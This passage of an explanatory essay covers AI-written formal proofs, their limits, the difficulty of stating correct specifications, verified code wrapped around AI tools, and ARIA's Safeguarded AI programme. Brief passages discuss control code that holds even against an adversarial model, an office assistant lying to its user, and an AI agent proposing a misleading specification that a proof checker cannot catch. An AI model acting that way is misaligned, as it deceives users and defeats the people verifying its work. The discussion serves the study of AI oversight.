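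The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

Large language models are hard to verify because nobody has found enough structure in their billions of weights for a proof to use, not because they have too many possible inputs. A program that reads a 64-megabyte file has more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs, vastly more than the 10^5,000 possible prompts of a thousand tokens. But programmers build software from loops and branches that each have a purpose, and a proof can describe a loop once and cover every input that passes through it. The new proofs concern theorems and conventional programs, and they don't show that proofs about trained networks have become easy.

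EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) also sets out the limits of the October guarantees. They apply to 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, so they don't cover code those tests never reach. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but only for inputs under 64 megabytes. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a processor design called RISC-V, so a fault in a real chip could break a program that is safe in the model.

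Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that covers a whole x86 program running under Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

The restriction to crashes matters more for ethics, because a program can run to the end and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break unwritten rules about how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Similarly, bad moral advice doesn't crash the chatbot, and the rule the advice breaks may not be written down anywhere.

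### Stating the right theorem

Once proofs are easy to produce, the remaining worry is that they prove the wrong thing. Suppose a program divides an estate among several heirs, and its specification requires only that the shares add up to the whole estate. A program that gives everything to the eldest heir meets this specification. An AI could easily prove this, and every proof checker would accept the proof.

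Mistakes like this are common even among specialists. Of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its AI-written mathematics papers, about 38 (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed, according to Novaknown. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which AI systems write programs and prove them correct in Lean. They judged the official specification to be arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems, although the benchmark's authors had accepted every one. They also found problems where two different specifications were both defensible. An instruction such as "treat the customer fairly" will leave far more room for disagreement than these programming exercises do.

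People who work with AI-written proofs report the same shift in effort. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes checking a long cryptography paper. Writing the basic definitions, which everyone has to trust, was harder than writing the proofs. Checking the paper also showed that one of the company's protocols had a slightly weaker privacy property than the paper claimed. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, leaving specification as the main challenge.

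Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has already moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the errors in OpenAI's files and in CLEVER support it. In mathematics and conventional software, the hard part is increasingly stating the right theorem rather than finding the proof. A developer who wants a proof about a large language model still faces both problems.

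The software projects avoided much of the specification problem by using existing tests, standards and code. The 123 libraries already had fuzz tests. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, follows its published standard. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a program translated from Rocq into Lean must keep the meaning of the original. Ethics has no such reference. A developer could use an older model as the reference and try to prove that its successor gives the same verdicts, but this would also preserve the older model's mistakes.

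Proofs that take little effort are more useful for the code around a model than for the model itself. For example, the office assistant can leak a customer's file by reading it and then sending an email. A small program could control access to both tools and refuse every email once the assistant has opened a customer file. Because this program is conventional code, a proof could cover every possible sequence of requests, including those from a model that is adversarial or makes serious errors. However, the rule would also block many harmless emails, and it would not stop the assistant from lying to the employee using it, because lying requires only text.

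### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has run a programme on these ideas since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs as the pump's verifier does.

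In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the plan. AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for modelling and verification. International agreement on gatekeepers also now seems less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

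The new emphasis is on verifying what AI produces, such as code, chip designs and control systems. This has a good precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. Proving large systems correct used to take too much work, but AI could change that. A proof about code also avoids most of the dispute over modelling people. But it covers what the AI produces rather than how the AI behaves, so an AI could write correct software for someone committing fraud.

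Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write and audit these, for instance by revealing edge cases and hidden assumptions. It is also funding research on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable, and how to combine their preferences when they disagree. Ammann leaves open how much of this work AI agents can do, because that depends on how well aligned they are. A checker will catch a false proof from an agent, but if the agent proposes a misleading specification, only a person who understands it will notice.
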